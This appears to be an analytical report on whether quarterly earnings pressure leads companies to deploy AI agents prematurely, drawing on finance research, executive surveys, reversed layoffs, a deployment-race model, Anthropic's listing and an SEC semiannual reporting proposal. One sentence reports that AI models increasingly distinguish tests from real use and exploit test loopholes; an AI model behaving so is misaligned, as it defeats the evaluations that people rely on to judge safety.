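The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it relies on economic theory and studies of other industries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that quarterly pressure on public companies leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years, but it makes this claim as one step in an argument about competition between AI developers and does not measure the effect.

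Companies do not normally publish the figures needed to make Tong and Zhang's comparison for agents, and they have reasons not to. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what UK annual reports disclose about AI, notes that being specific about risks may expose a company to legal claims or alarm its investors.

Data on incidents are easier to find. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) collects 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and checks which ones companies had covered in their US securities filings. A researcher could use similar data to see whether incidents are more common at companies that only just met their forecasts, as Caskey and Ozel did with workplace injuries. The comparison would be less reliable than theirs, because the databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Large companies attract more analysts and more journalists, so they could appear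 to have both more earnings pressure and more incidents.

Pak's *Ownership, Corporate Ambidexterity, and AI Adoption* compares companies owned by short-term investors, such as hedge funds, with companies owned by more patient investors. It examines whether the companies use AI for monitoring or for innovation, but not how carefully they deploy it.

### Executives' pay and talk about AI

The study closest to a direct test, *AI Washing* (Li, 2025), concerns what companies say about AI. "AI washing" means exaggerating or inventing investment in AI. The study examined 721 US listed companies outside the technology sector between 2016 and 2024. Li measured what companies said by how much managers discussed their own company's AI work in the prepared part of quarterly earnings calls, and what companies did by the share of employees whose online résumés described AI-related work.

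Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, mostly because large, well-funded companies tend to do both. When Li compared each company only with itself over time, more talk did not lead to more AI hiring in the following two years, although it had before 2019. In 246 cases, a company discussed its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years.

Li then measured chief executives' incentives by how many dollars they gain when the share price rises by 1%. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, talk about AI rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at companies in the top fifth for these incentives than at those in the bottom fifth. This is a large difference, since a standard deviation measures how much the companies' figures typically vary. Hiring of AI staff rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation more, and the estimate was too imprecise to show clearly that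 it rose more at all.

This measure of incentives is an imperfect guide to myopia. A founder who plans to hold a large stake for 20 years gains a lot of money from a 1% rise in the share price but has little reason to care about the price this quarter. In Stein's model, the problem comes from caring about today's price, and another of Li's tests fits that model better. On calls in the week before a share sale, when a high price is most useful, companies talked much more about AI without employing more AI staff.

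Talking about AI seems to lift share prices for a while. In a later summary of the study, Li reports that one standard deviation more talk was associated with a share return 0.2% higher over the three days around the earnings announcement, but 1.9% lower within a year. The same increase in AI staff was associated with a 12-month return 9.3% higher. The long-run figures depend on the method, since the 2025 version had found that talk was still associated with higher returns after a year, though less so at companies that did not follow it with hiring. *Speculation in the Age of AI* also found that investors overvalue exaggerating companies for about three quarters.

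Cao, Liu and colleagues found that companies' statements about AI are more truthful. *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* reports that what companies write about AI in their annual reports is closely related to how many AI jobs they advertise. The results may not conflict, because annual reports carry more legal risk than presentations to analysts, and Li also found that talk and hiring are correlated across companies.

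Li's study provides little evidence about a retailer that rents a refund agent from a developer, because it excluded outsourced AI work. It also suggests a reason why pressure might lead to fewer hasty launches. If talk alone raises the share price, the retailer's chief executive can praise the agent on the earnings call while it is still in a small trial. But talk doesn't increase reported profit, so a manager who is short of an earnings target needs real savings.

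Boards may also be giving executives a more direct incentive to deploy early. According to a pay consultant in Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, the boards that have tied executive pay to AI goals have done so mainly through annual bonuses. Some of these boards assess progress on adopting AI. An executive with such a goal might rush a launch in December even if profit were above forecast.

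### Job cuts in the name of AI

Companies can raise profit most quickly with agents by cutting staff. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of announcements by US public companies over five years. As announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts caused by AI. Ma, a business professor, attributes this to managers' need to show a quick financial return on their spending. The explanation is plausible, but investment and job cuts could also have risen together because AI became better at the work.

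Some of the companies began laying people off to free up money for AI before spending it. They risked losing their backup staff before anyone knew how well the AI worked.

The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, so if managers made these cuts to please investors, many were disappointed. Angelo (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Eighty percent of the companies had reduced their workforce, and those reductions were unrelated to the return on AI.

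Companies may blame layoffs on AI even when no working AI system is involved. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some companies use AI to make job cuts sound like good news, since investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). Management professor Peter Cappelli makes a similar point in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, calling AI "the kind of thing investors want to hear." These cuts may well be a response to financial pressure, but they are not examples of premature deployment if the company didn't deploy any AI.

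People Managing People's *Employee AI Fears in 2026* cites nearly 55,000 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. This total is hard to interpret because an unknown share of the cuts would have happened anyway. In a survey reported by People Matters, companies attributed their workforce reductions to AI adoption (44%), reorganization (42%) and tight budgets (39%), and many evidently gave more than one reason.

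Profitable companies cut jobs too. Fortune (2026) reports that ASML, which makes machines for producing computer chips, announced 1,700 job cuts in January 2026 after a year in which sales rose 16%. The company said it was acting "at a moment of strength." There is no sign here that ASML was slightly short of a demanding forecast, which can happen even when profit is rising.

### What surveys say about pressure and readiness

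Avalara, which sells tax-compliance software, ran the largest survey on the subject. It questioned more than 1,500 finance chiefs and other senior finance leaders in the United States, Britain, India and Australia, all with recent experience of AI agents. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* reports that half said they were under significant career pressure to show a return from agents in the finance department, and another 42% said the pressure was moderate.

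Asked about priorities, 29% of respondents said they focused entirely on speed, 41% said mostly on speed, and 7% put governance first. For 36%, nobody was specifically responsible for understanding how the agents worked, though more than half of that group were hiring or training someone. Asked who would be accountable if an agent made a serious mistake, 23% said it would be unclear or that no single person or team would be.

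Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, surveyed 260 practitioners, and 64% said their company had deployed agents before it was ready.

Both companies gain from such findings, because customers who worry about weak controls are more likely to buy software that promises better ones. The respondents may still have answered honestly. A vendor is more likely to influence the results by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicize. Avalara also surveyed only people who had already used agents, which leaves out companies that decided to wait.

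"Ready" can also mean different things. An engineer who looks after data quality may call an agent unready because it makes mistakes that the company could cheaply correct later. *Sell First, Fix Later* showed that, for ordinary software, launching an imperfect product can be the best choice even for a patient owner. The 64% figure therefore does not show that 64% of companies harmed their long-run interests.

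Pressure to show returns also differs from earnings pressure. Suppose the retailer's board gives its finance chief a year to prove that the refund agent pays for itself. A careful trial that counts the agent's mistakes would satisfy the board, and might be the best way to do so. It would not help a finance chief who needs $1 million by the end of the quarter. A family-owned company may also demand returns from its agents, although no analyst forecasts its profit. The surveys would be more informative if they compared listed companies with unlisted ones, or companies just short of a target with other companies.

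More neutral bodies have asked different questions in their surveys. Ma cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their company. That would help explain why finance chiefs feel pressed for results, but it does not show how they respond. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment by university researchers with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Managers who received information about AI displacing jobs scaled back their plans for using it. So managers may slow deployment even if the executives above them want to hurry.

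Some customers of early agents knew they were buying an unfinished product. *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports on a March 2025 survey of just over 40 customers by the research firm CB Insights. Nearly half named reliability as a problem, and one called the purchase "a bit of a gamble" because the agent could not yet connect to all the systems it needed. Agents have improved a great deal since.

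### Companies that changed course

Stone (2026), in *AI Reality Checks*, says that Klarna, Salesforce and Duolingo made mass layoffs before their agents worked, and that some of them have since rehired. This is an opinion article about customer service and gives no dates or figures. The individual cases are less clear-cut than Stone suggests.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats after one month in use. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents and estimated that it would add $40 million to that year's profit. Customers could still ask for a person, and Klarna said they were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality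 had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

This is the clearest admission by any of these companies that saving money had reduced quality. It is not evidence of a quarterly target, though, because Klarna did not list its shares until September 2025 and so had no public analyst consensus to meet in 2024. Klarna did have a reason to impress future shareholders, which is one of the motives in Stein's model and fits Li's finding about share sales, but Siemiatkowski did not give the coming listing as the reason. The missing safeguard seems to have been a longer trial, since one month is a short time to judge service quality.

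Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a closer match in one respect, because it was already listed. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized, saying that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant.

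Earnings pressure is an unlikely explanation for the bank's job cuts. Its financial year had ended on June 30, so the cuts came too late to raise that year's record profit of more than A$10 billion, and the pay of 45 people is tiny by comparison. The bank's mistake was to cut the jobs without making sure the work had gone. It could reverse the decision within weeks because most of the staff had not yet left, which shows the value of keeping people until an agent has been shown to work. The voice bot may also have been too simple to count as an agent. Neither Klarna nor the bank appears to have published the cost of reversing its decision.

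Salesforce, a listed software company, cut 4,000 customer-support jobs in 2025, according to People Managing People. Rohde notes that the company said AI had reduced its need to hire in customer service and engineering. Salesforce also sells AI agents, so it has a commercial motive, separate from any earnings target, to announce that AI can replace its own staff.

According to Ma, the share price of Block, a listed financial technology company, jumped on news that it would cut staff because of AI. The chance of a similar jump gives other executives a reason to cite AI whatever their motive for cutting jobs, and they are unlikely to admit that they made cuts to meet a financial target. A company's statement that AI made the jobs unnecessary is therefore weak evidence that it did.

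These cases are also a biased sample, because they became known only when famous companies publicly reversed their decisions. They would not include companies that launched an agent too early and kept it despite its mistakes, or companies that launched early and did well.

### Companies that held back

Many companies have been cautious. In six of the seven business processes Avalara asked about, fewer than 15% of finance leaders let AI act alone with people reviewing only exceptions. In the seventh, financial planning, 19% did. In all seven, the most common arrangement was for AI to recommend an action and a person to approve it. The same leaders who said they valued speed over governance had mostly kept the human check, much as Bain found in its survey of companies generally.

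Companies may favor speed in a survey and still be careful with payments and tax returns. Their human approval steps could also be weaker than they sound, for the reasons given in the previous section. But if career pressure regularly led finance chiefs to remove human approval, we would expect more of them to have done so by now.

According to the software company ManageEngine, Gartner expects businesses to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls. This forecast supports both sides of the argument, since cancelling a project with poor controls is responsible, but it also means that the company started the project without good controls.

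Stone, who is critical of most companies in the article, describes executives and, to some extent, investors as unusually willing to wait for AI to pay off. That patience may be running out. Cappelli says in CFO Brew's article that finance chiefs are "starting to close the open checkbook" and to ask about the cost of mistakes. Closer attention to spending could end careless projects, or it could put pressure on the staff and tests that keep the remaining agents safe.

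### How strong is each link?

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each link in the chain from a threatened profit target to harm. It splits the second link in two because the evidence that managers cut spending is much stronger than the evidence that they rush projects.

| Link | Best evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profit target is at risk | Company accounts and analysts' forecasts | Unlisted companies publish less | Strong |
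| Managers cut spending | Research and overhead grow more slowly at companies that just meet forecasts | Companies partly choose which side of the target they land on | Moderate |
| Managers hurry a project that saves money | Avalara's respondents put speed first | Nobody has linked the hurry to earnings targets | Weak |
| The cut or the hurry weakens an agent's safeguards | Similar patterns in web tracking and cybersecurity | No data on spending, and most companies keep human approval | Very weak |
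| Harm becomes likelier | Failures that reached customers, and an experiment on reviewing agents' actions | Few comparisons between real companies with more and less oversight | Weak to moderate |

Even if every step in this chain is true, the deployment is premature only if the company itself loses by it. There is some evidence that incidents are costly. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports that shares in five US financial companies lost an average of 21% after AI incidents. Five companies are too few to show what usually happens, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, a bank's shareholders would have good reason to object to a hasty launch.

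The evidence is weakest on whether companies cut safeguards, although such cuts could be common without showing up in company accounts. Human approval is easier to observe, and the surveys suggest that most companies have kept it so far. The surveys provide much less evidence about how carefully people review the agent's work, or whether anyone tests the agent again after launch.

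## Is the cause quarterly earnings, or competition and fashion?

Quarterly earnings cannot be the only reason companies release AI systems hastily, because critics accused several AI developers of haste while they were private and did not have to report quarterly earnings. Competition explains these cases better. At ordinary companies that use AI agents, an early launch could also come from imitation, overconfidence or an honest mistake. Nobody seems to have collected the data needed to tell these causes apart.

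### Other reasons to hurry

Suppose the retailer launches its refund agent before the red team has finished. Its managers may have a profit target to reach, but they may also fear losing customers to a competitor with faster refunds. That fear might lead even a patient owner to launch early, in which case the launch would not count as premature deployment but could be just as dangerous.

The managers may simply be copying other retailers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that copying can be rational for managers who worry about their reputations. When many companies make the same mistake, outsiders tend to blame bad luck, but a manager who fails alone looks incompetent.

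Overconfident managers hurry because they see little need for more tests. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) identified overconfident chief executives as those who habitually held stock options long after it made sense to cash them in. These executives believed in their companies' future enough to risk their own money on it, so they were not focused on the short term.

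A careful company could also run every test it planned, see good results and still release a dangerous system. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reliable testing before release has become harder because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

These causes can also reinforce one another. If other retailers save money with agents, analysts may raise their profit forecasts for this retailer too, so competition creates the earnings pressure.

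### A race that patient owners would join

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The model uses continuous time, but a simplified version with a single decision shows the main idea.

The first developer to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if all goes well, wins a prize *V*. The other developer gets *S*, which is close to zero. With probability *p* the system causes a catastrophe that costs each developer *D*, whichever of them deployed it. A developer that expects its rival to deploy can therefore compare two payoffs:

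Deploy first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*

Let the rival go first: (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*

The expected loss from catastrophe, *pD*, appears in both lines and cancels out, so the developer should deploy whenever (1 − *p*)(*V* − *S*) is greater than *I*, however large the catastrophe.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, second place is worth nothing, deployment costs $10 billion, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each developer $300 billion. The table shows one developer's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

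| | Rival would wait | Rival would deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −150 |
| Deploy first | −110 | −110 |

If the rival would deploy, going first loses $110 billion on average but waiting loses $150 billion, so the developer deploys.

This calculation includes no quarterly target. Tan notes that the result holds however patient the players are. In the simplified version, patience could even make matters worse, because a patient owner puts more value on a prize that arrives years after the cost.

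A developer in this race deploys if the prize is worth more than $20 billion, but after accounting for the risk of catastrophe, it expects to profit only if the prize exceeds $320 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", in which a rational developer deploys even though it expects to lose. Doubling the damage to $600 billion raises the upper limit to $620 billion and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

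The result depends on what a developer expects its rival to do. In the table's first column, a developer that trusts its rival to wait should also wait. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Their model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes the race is already under way. Which model fits today's developers depends on whether each could trust and verify a rival's promise to slow down.

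It also matters that the catastrophe hurts both developers equally. If the developer that waited lost only $200 billion, waiting would cost it $100 billion on average, less than the $110 billion it would lose by deploying.

This makes the model a poor description of the retailer. When its refund agent overpays customers, the retailer alone bears the loss. Coming second is not ruinous either, because the retailer can buy much the same agent next quarter. The race model applies best to developers of the most powerful systems, and even there the prize for second place may be well above zero, since several developers now earn large revenues.

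In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics, defined as racing that increases the risk of unsafe releases, tied with AI systems that have dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that, without further precautions, competition will lead to catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. Because the definition includes the increased risk, the survey measured how much experts worry about that effect and did not test whether it exists.

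### Do unlisted companies behave differently?

If quarterly earnings matter a lot, listed companies should behave differently from unlisted ones. No published study seems to have made this comparison for AI agents, but several have made it for investment and research.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with unlisted ones of similar size in the same industries. The unlisted companies invested about 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. Unlisted companies also increased investment more when their investment opportunities improved. This difference in response was greatest in industries where share prices react most to profit news, as Stein's model would predict.

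Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms*, using US tax returns, which cover a much more representative set of unlisted companies. Listed companies invested more than comparable unlisted ones, especially in research. Companies also shifted investment towards research after listing and away from it after leaving the stock market. Asker and colleagues had measured investment in fixed assets, which leaves out research, the spending that most resembles AI safety work.

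Access to money may explain some of the disagreement. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, studied natural gas drilling and found that listed companies responded more than unlisted ones to opportunities that required a lot of capital. Unlisted companies sold some of these projects to listed ones, presumably because they could not raise the money themselves. Developing advanced AI also takes a lot of capital, so a listing might ease the pressure on a developer to find funding while adding pressure to meet quarterly earnings targets.

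Listed and unlisted companies are hard to compare fairly because companies choose whether to list. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed this by studying US companies that had all applied to go public, some of which withdrew and stayed private. A company was more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq stock index fell in the two months after it applied, and such a fall presumably has little to do with the quality of that company's research. Bernstein could therefore use the index to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies.

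Going public did not change how many patents companies produced, but later patents cited the new ones about 40% less. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying businesses that had patents.

Bernstein's method assumes that the market's fall affected later research only by stopping the listing. A fall could also make it harder for a company that withdrew to raise money privately, although that would tend to understate any harm from listing. The results also don't show that quarterly targets were to blame, since inventors may have left because they could finally sell their shares. The effect may also differ by industry. In *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, Acharya and Xu (2017) found that listed companies had better patent records than unlisted ones in industries that rely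 heavily on outside finance, but not in others.

Together, these studies don't establish that listing makes companies short-sighted. Bernstein's result suggests checking whether experienced safety researchers leave an AI developer after it goes public. The drop in injuries after private equity buyouts is more directly about safety, but it may have had other causes.

### Haste at private AI developers

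OpenAI has never been publicly traded, yet it has faced accusations of haste for years. Several of its safety researchers resigned in 2024, and Tan reports that they worried that product release deadlines were taking precedence over safety. These researchers knew the company well, but outsiders cannot check how many tests it shortened or why.

OpenAI's history also shows that investors can put great pressure on a private company. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so this was not clearly a dispute about safety. But it showed that a board with the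 legal power to overrule management may be unable to use it, even when the company has no public shareholders.

Private developers have financial targets too. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on the investment site Augment, reports that part of Amazon's commitment of up to $33 billion to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, depended on milestones. The page does not specify the milestones, but a payment that depends on reaching a goal could tempt managers in the same way as an earnings target. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other to go public.

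Developers also commit to buying computing power long before they have the revenue to pay for it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first public filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts total computing commitments in an amended filing at $895.4 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly to afford them, which gives it a reason to release new models whether or not analysts publish forecasts.

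This pressure is easy to overstate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A company with that much cash can afford to delay a product for a few months.

Anthropic's third quarter also fits poorly with the idea that developers cut spending to protect profit. According to Rijo, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. It was about to sell shares to the public and could presumably have reported a profit by buying less. Investors may have looked at other figures, though. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% and worries more that revenue grew by "only" 45% in three months.

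A fast-growing developer's most important target may therefore be revenue. A manager can cut the safety budget to meet a profit target, but this doesn't increase revenue, while releasing a model sooner does. So revenue pressure would threaten testing time more than testing budgets, and studies of spending cuts would not measure that effect.

The evidence from private developers counts strongly against quarterly reporting as the sole cause of haste, but less strongly against Stein's broader theory, in which a company that needs to sell new shares also has a reason to impress investors now. That theory could apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold shares privately many times before either tried to list.

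### Anthropic becomes a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty comes from its status as a Delaware public benefit corporation.

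Anthropic's prospectus contains unusually severe warnings. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a statement that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if it is not developed responsibly. Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards might prove inadequate. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so their length doesn't show how cautious the company is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

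Mowshowitz also reads the document as the reasoning of a company in a race. On this reading, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down on its own.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a group of critics who published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before trading began. They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the AI safety advocate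 Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur and prominent supporter of faster AI development. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's early allies in the safety movement have also broken with it.

Everything the signatories complained about happened while Anthropic was private. They blamed a race and a desire for power, and did not mention quarterly profits. They were giving their judgment, not testing causes, but their statement does not support the idea that Anthropic's listing was the original problem.

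Anthropic disputes the charge of recklessness. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could control them. According to NPR, he said the company would not give in to commercial or political pressure, and that the money from the listing made it better able to do the right thing. In a September essay, he had argued that building AI too fast is reckless but that refusing to build it could leave it to authoritarian powers, and he had called for developers to pace their work. Altman similarly called the "race dynamic" between developers a bad thing. Blaming the race is convenient for both companies because it makes others seem responsible for their own speed.

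### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot stop

Public-benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Anthropic acknowledges that the status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

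The trust does not fully control its majority on the board. NPR reports that it can appoint four of the seven directors, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that it elects three directly and only nominates the fourth, who needs the consent of a board committee that the company's founders are likely to control. On general shareholder matters, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes regardless of how many shares they own.

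The trustees also have no say in daily decisions. If managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees might be unable to remove a majority of the directors. Founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust, which according to NPR requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for extra tests.

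The founders' voting control should weaken earnings pressure in one respect. Outside shareholders cannot outvote them, so managers have little to fear from a hostile takeover or an impatient fund. The founders can probably miss a forecast to finish testing if they choose to.

But the structure protects the founders' judgment, so it protects safety only if they choose to. Each founder owned shares worth more than $20 billion when trading began, though all have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR, and non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. In Stein's model, people who plan to sell soon care most about today's price. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

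Nobody can know this yet. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for just over two weeks and had not published results for a quarter that began after the listing. Even one such quarter would not settle much, because Anthropic could hurry a release in early 2027 in response to a rival's new model, or delay one because the model was unfinished.

### Tests that would separate the causes

The causes predict different patterns, though most of the data needed to check them are private.

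| Pattern | Cause it would support | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies slightly short of a forecast launch more agents or check them less, whatever their rivals do | Earnings pressure | Launch dates, safeguard records, profits and forecasts |
| Launches or weaker checks cluster around dates when executives' shares vest (become theirs to sell) | Concern for the current share price | Vesting schedules, launch dates, safeguard records |
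| Listed and unlisted companies alike hurry after a direct rival's release | Competition | Planned and actual release dates, lists of rivals |
| Companies follow admired firms with which they don't compete | Imitation | Launch dates, links such as shared directors |
| Managers regularly expect fewer failures than occur | Overconfidence | Predictions made before launch, later failure rates |
| Predictions are too high about as often as too low | Honest error | The same |

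Looking for launches just before the end of a quarter could mislead, though it seems the simplest test. Savings build up week by week, so launching the refund agent two weeks before the quarter ends would add only about $150,000 to that quarter's profit. A company trying to reach a profit target should launch earlier, as soon as it sees the shortfall coming. A cluster of releases in the last days of a quarter would fit better with managers wanting something new to show investors on the earnings call.

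Many companies' quarters end in March, June, September and December, so trade shows and holidays could also cause launches to cluster near those dates. Researchers could test this by comparing companies whose quarters end in different months. If launches cluster around the end of each company's own quarter, seasonal events don't explain the pattern.

A fault in an agent may appear weeks after a hasty launch, and a journalist may report it months later, so researchers studying incidents would need the date the company deployed the agent. Public incident databases often lack this date. Researchers would also need data on many companies. If 5% of companies had a serious agent incident in a normal year and earnings pressure raised this to 7.5%, a study would need about 1,500 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tong and Zhang's study of research cuts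 had fewer cases than that, even with 22 years of data.

The dates when executives' equity vests are useful because boards usually set them years in advance, so a rival's latest release cannot have influenced them. A rise in launches around those dates would be hard to explain by competition. US companies disclose many of these dates for their top executives, but they rarely disclose when they start using an AI agent internally.

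The companies that sell agents probably have the best data. Their systems can record when each customer starts using an agent, how many of its actions a person approves, and when somebody relaxes the approval rules. A researcher could match these records with customers' profits and forecasts, then hold the technology constant by comparing listed and unlisted customers that use the same agent. The records would not capture red-teaming that customers do outside those systems. Sellers would need to remove customers' names after the matching, and they may be reluctant to reveal how lightly people supervise their products.

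For AI developers, the closest match to Bernstein's study is a comparison between Anthropic, which completed its listing, and OpenAI, which filed preliminary papers in June and later delayed its plans. Researchers could compare how long each company tests its models before and after November 2026, how often it postpones a release, and how many safety staff leave. Two companies are too few for a statistical test, and each reacts to the other's releases. Researchers might learn more from internal records of who asked for a delay and why managers refused it than from the dates.

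## Would less frequent reporting help?

Less frequent reporting would probably do little to protect the safeguards on AI agents. Most companies would keep announcing quarterly profits, so analysts would still have something to forecast. Companies that stopped would face weaker pressure in some quarters but also give outsiders fewer chances to learn of trouble. Studies of past changes in reporting rules disagree on whether frequent reports make managers cut investment.

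### The proposal to report twice a year

US listed companies file three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q, and an annual report. On May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, proposed letting them replace the three quarterly reports with one half-year report on a new Form 10-S. According to *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026), the new form would require the same kinds of information as Form 10-Q, including financial statements reviewed by an outside accountant, managers' discussion of the results, legal proceedings and material changes in risks. A company would opt in by ticking a box on its annual report and could not switch back until the next one.

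In the United States, the SEC required only half-yearly reports from 1955 to 1970, though they contained little more than sales and profit.

The SEC hopes that lighter reporting requirements will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. Its proposal, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company about $330,000 a year and that one half-year report would cost $132,000. For the retailer from the earlier sections, which earns roughly $50 million a quarter, the $198,000 saving is about 0.1% of annual profit.

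The other argument is that less frequent reporting would reduce short-termism. In September 2025, President Trump called for half-yearly reports so that managers could concentrate on the long term. FCLTGlobal, an organization that promotes long-term investing, told the SEC that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors. But the SEC doubts that the change would affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and says that executive pay and companies' own profit forecasts may matter more than the reporting cycle.

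### Who opposes it, and why

The SEC had received more than 63,000 individual letters by the July 6 deadline, and about 99% of them opposed the plan, according to Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a law firm's summary. Another 66,000 people signed form letters. By August 8 there were more than 170,000 original letters, 99.5% of them opposed, according to a tracker kept by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, and cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

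People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample. Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 4,000 members of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, in which 62% opposed half-yearly reporting. In LexBlog's *Commenting on the Comment Letters* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton writes that companies and their lawyers mostly support the plan. The only company she found that had said outright it would switch was the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

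Critics most often object that investors would learn important news later. Large investors can partly make up for this, for example by buying satellite images to help judge how a retailer is doing, but most individuals cannot. Company insiders would also have longer to trade on what only they know. Accountants add that the plan would drop two of the three reviews they carry out during the year, so errors could go unnoticed for longer. Other critics doubt the savings, because many companies would still have to prepare quarterly figures for their lenders.

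Atkins, the SEC's chairman, replied that many of the letters misunderstood the plan, which gives companies a choice and leaves them free to announce quarterly earnings. He gave the example of a biotechnology company that has no revenue and is waiting for a regulator to approve its drug, so investors learn little from its quarterly accounts.

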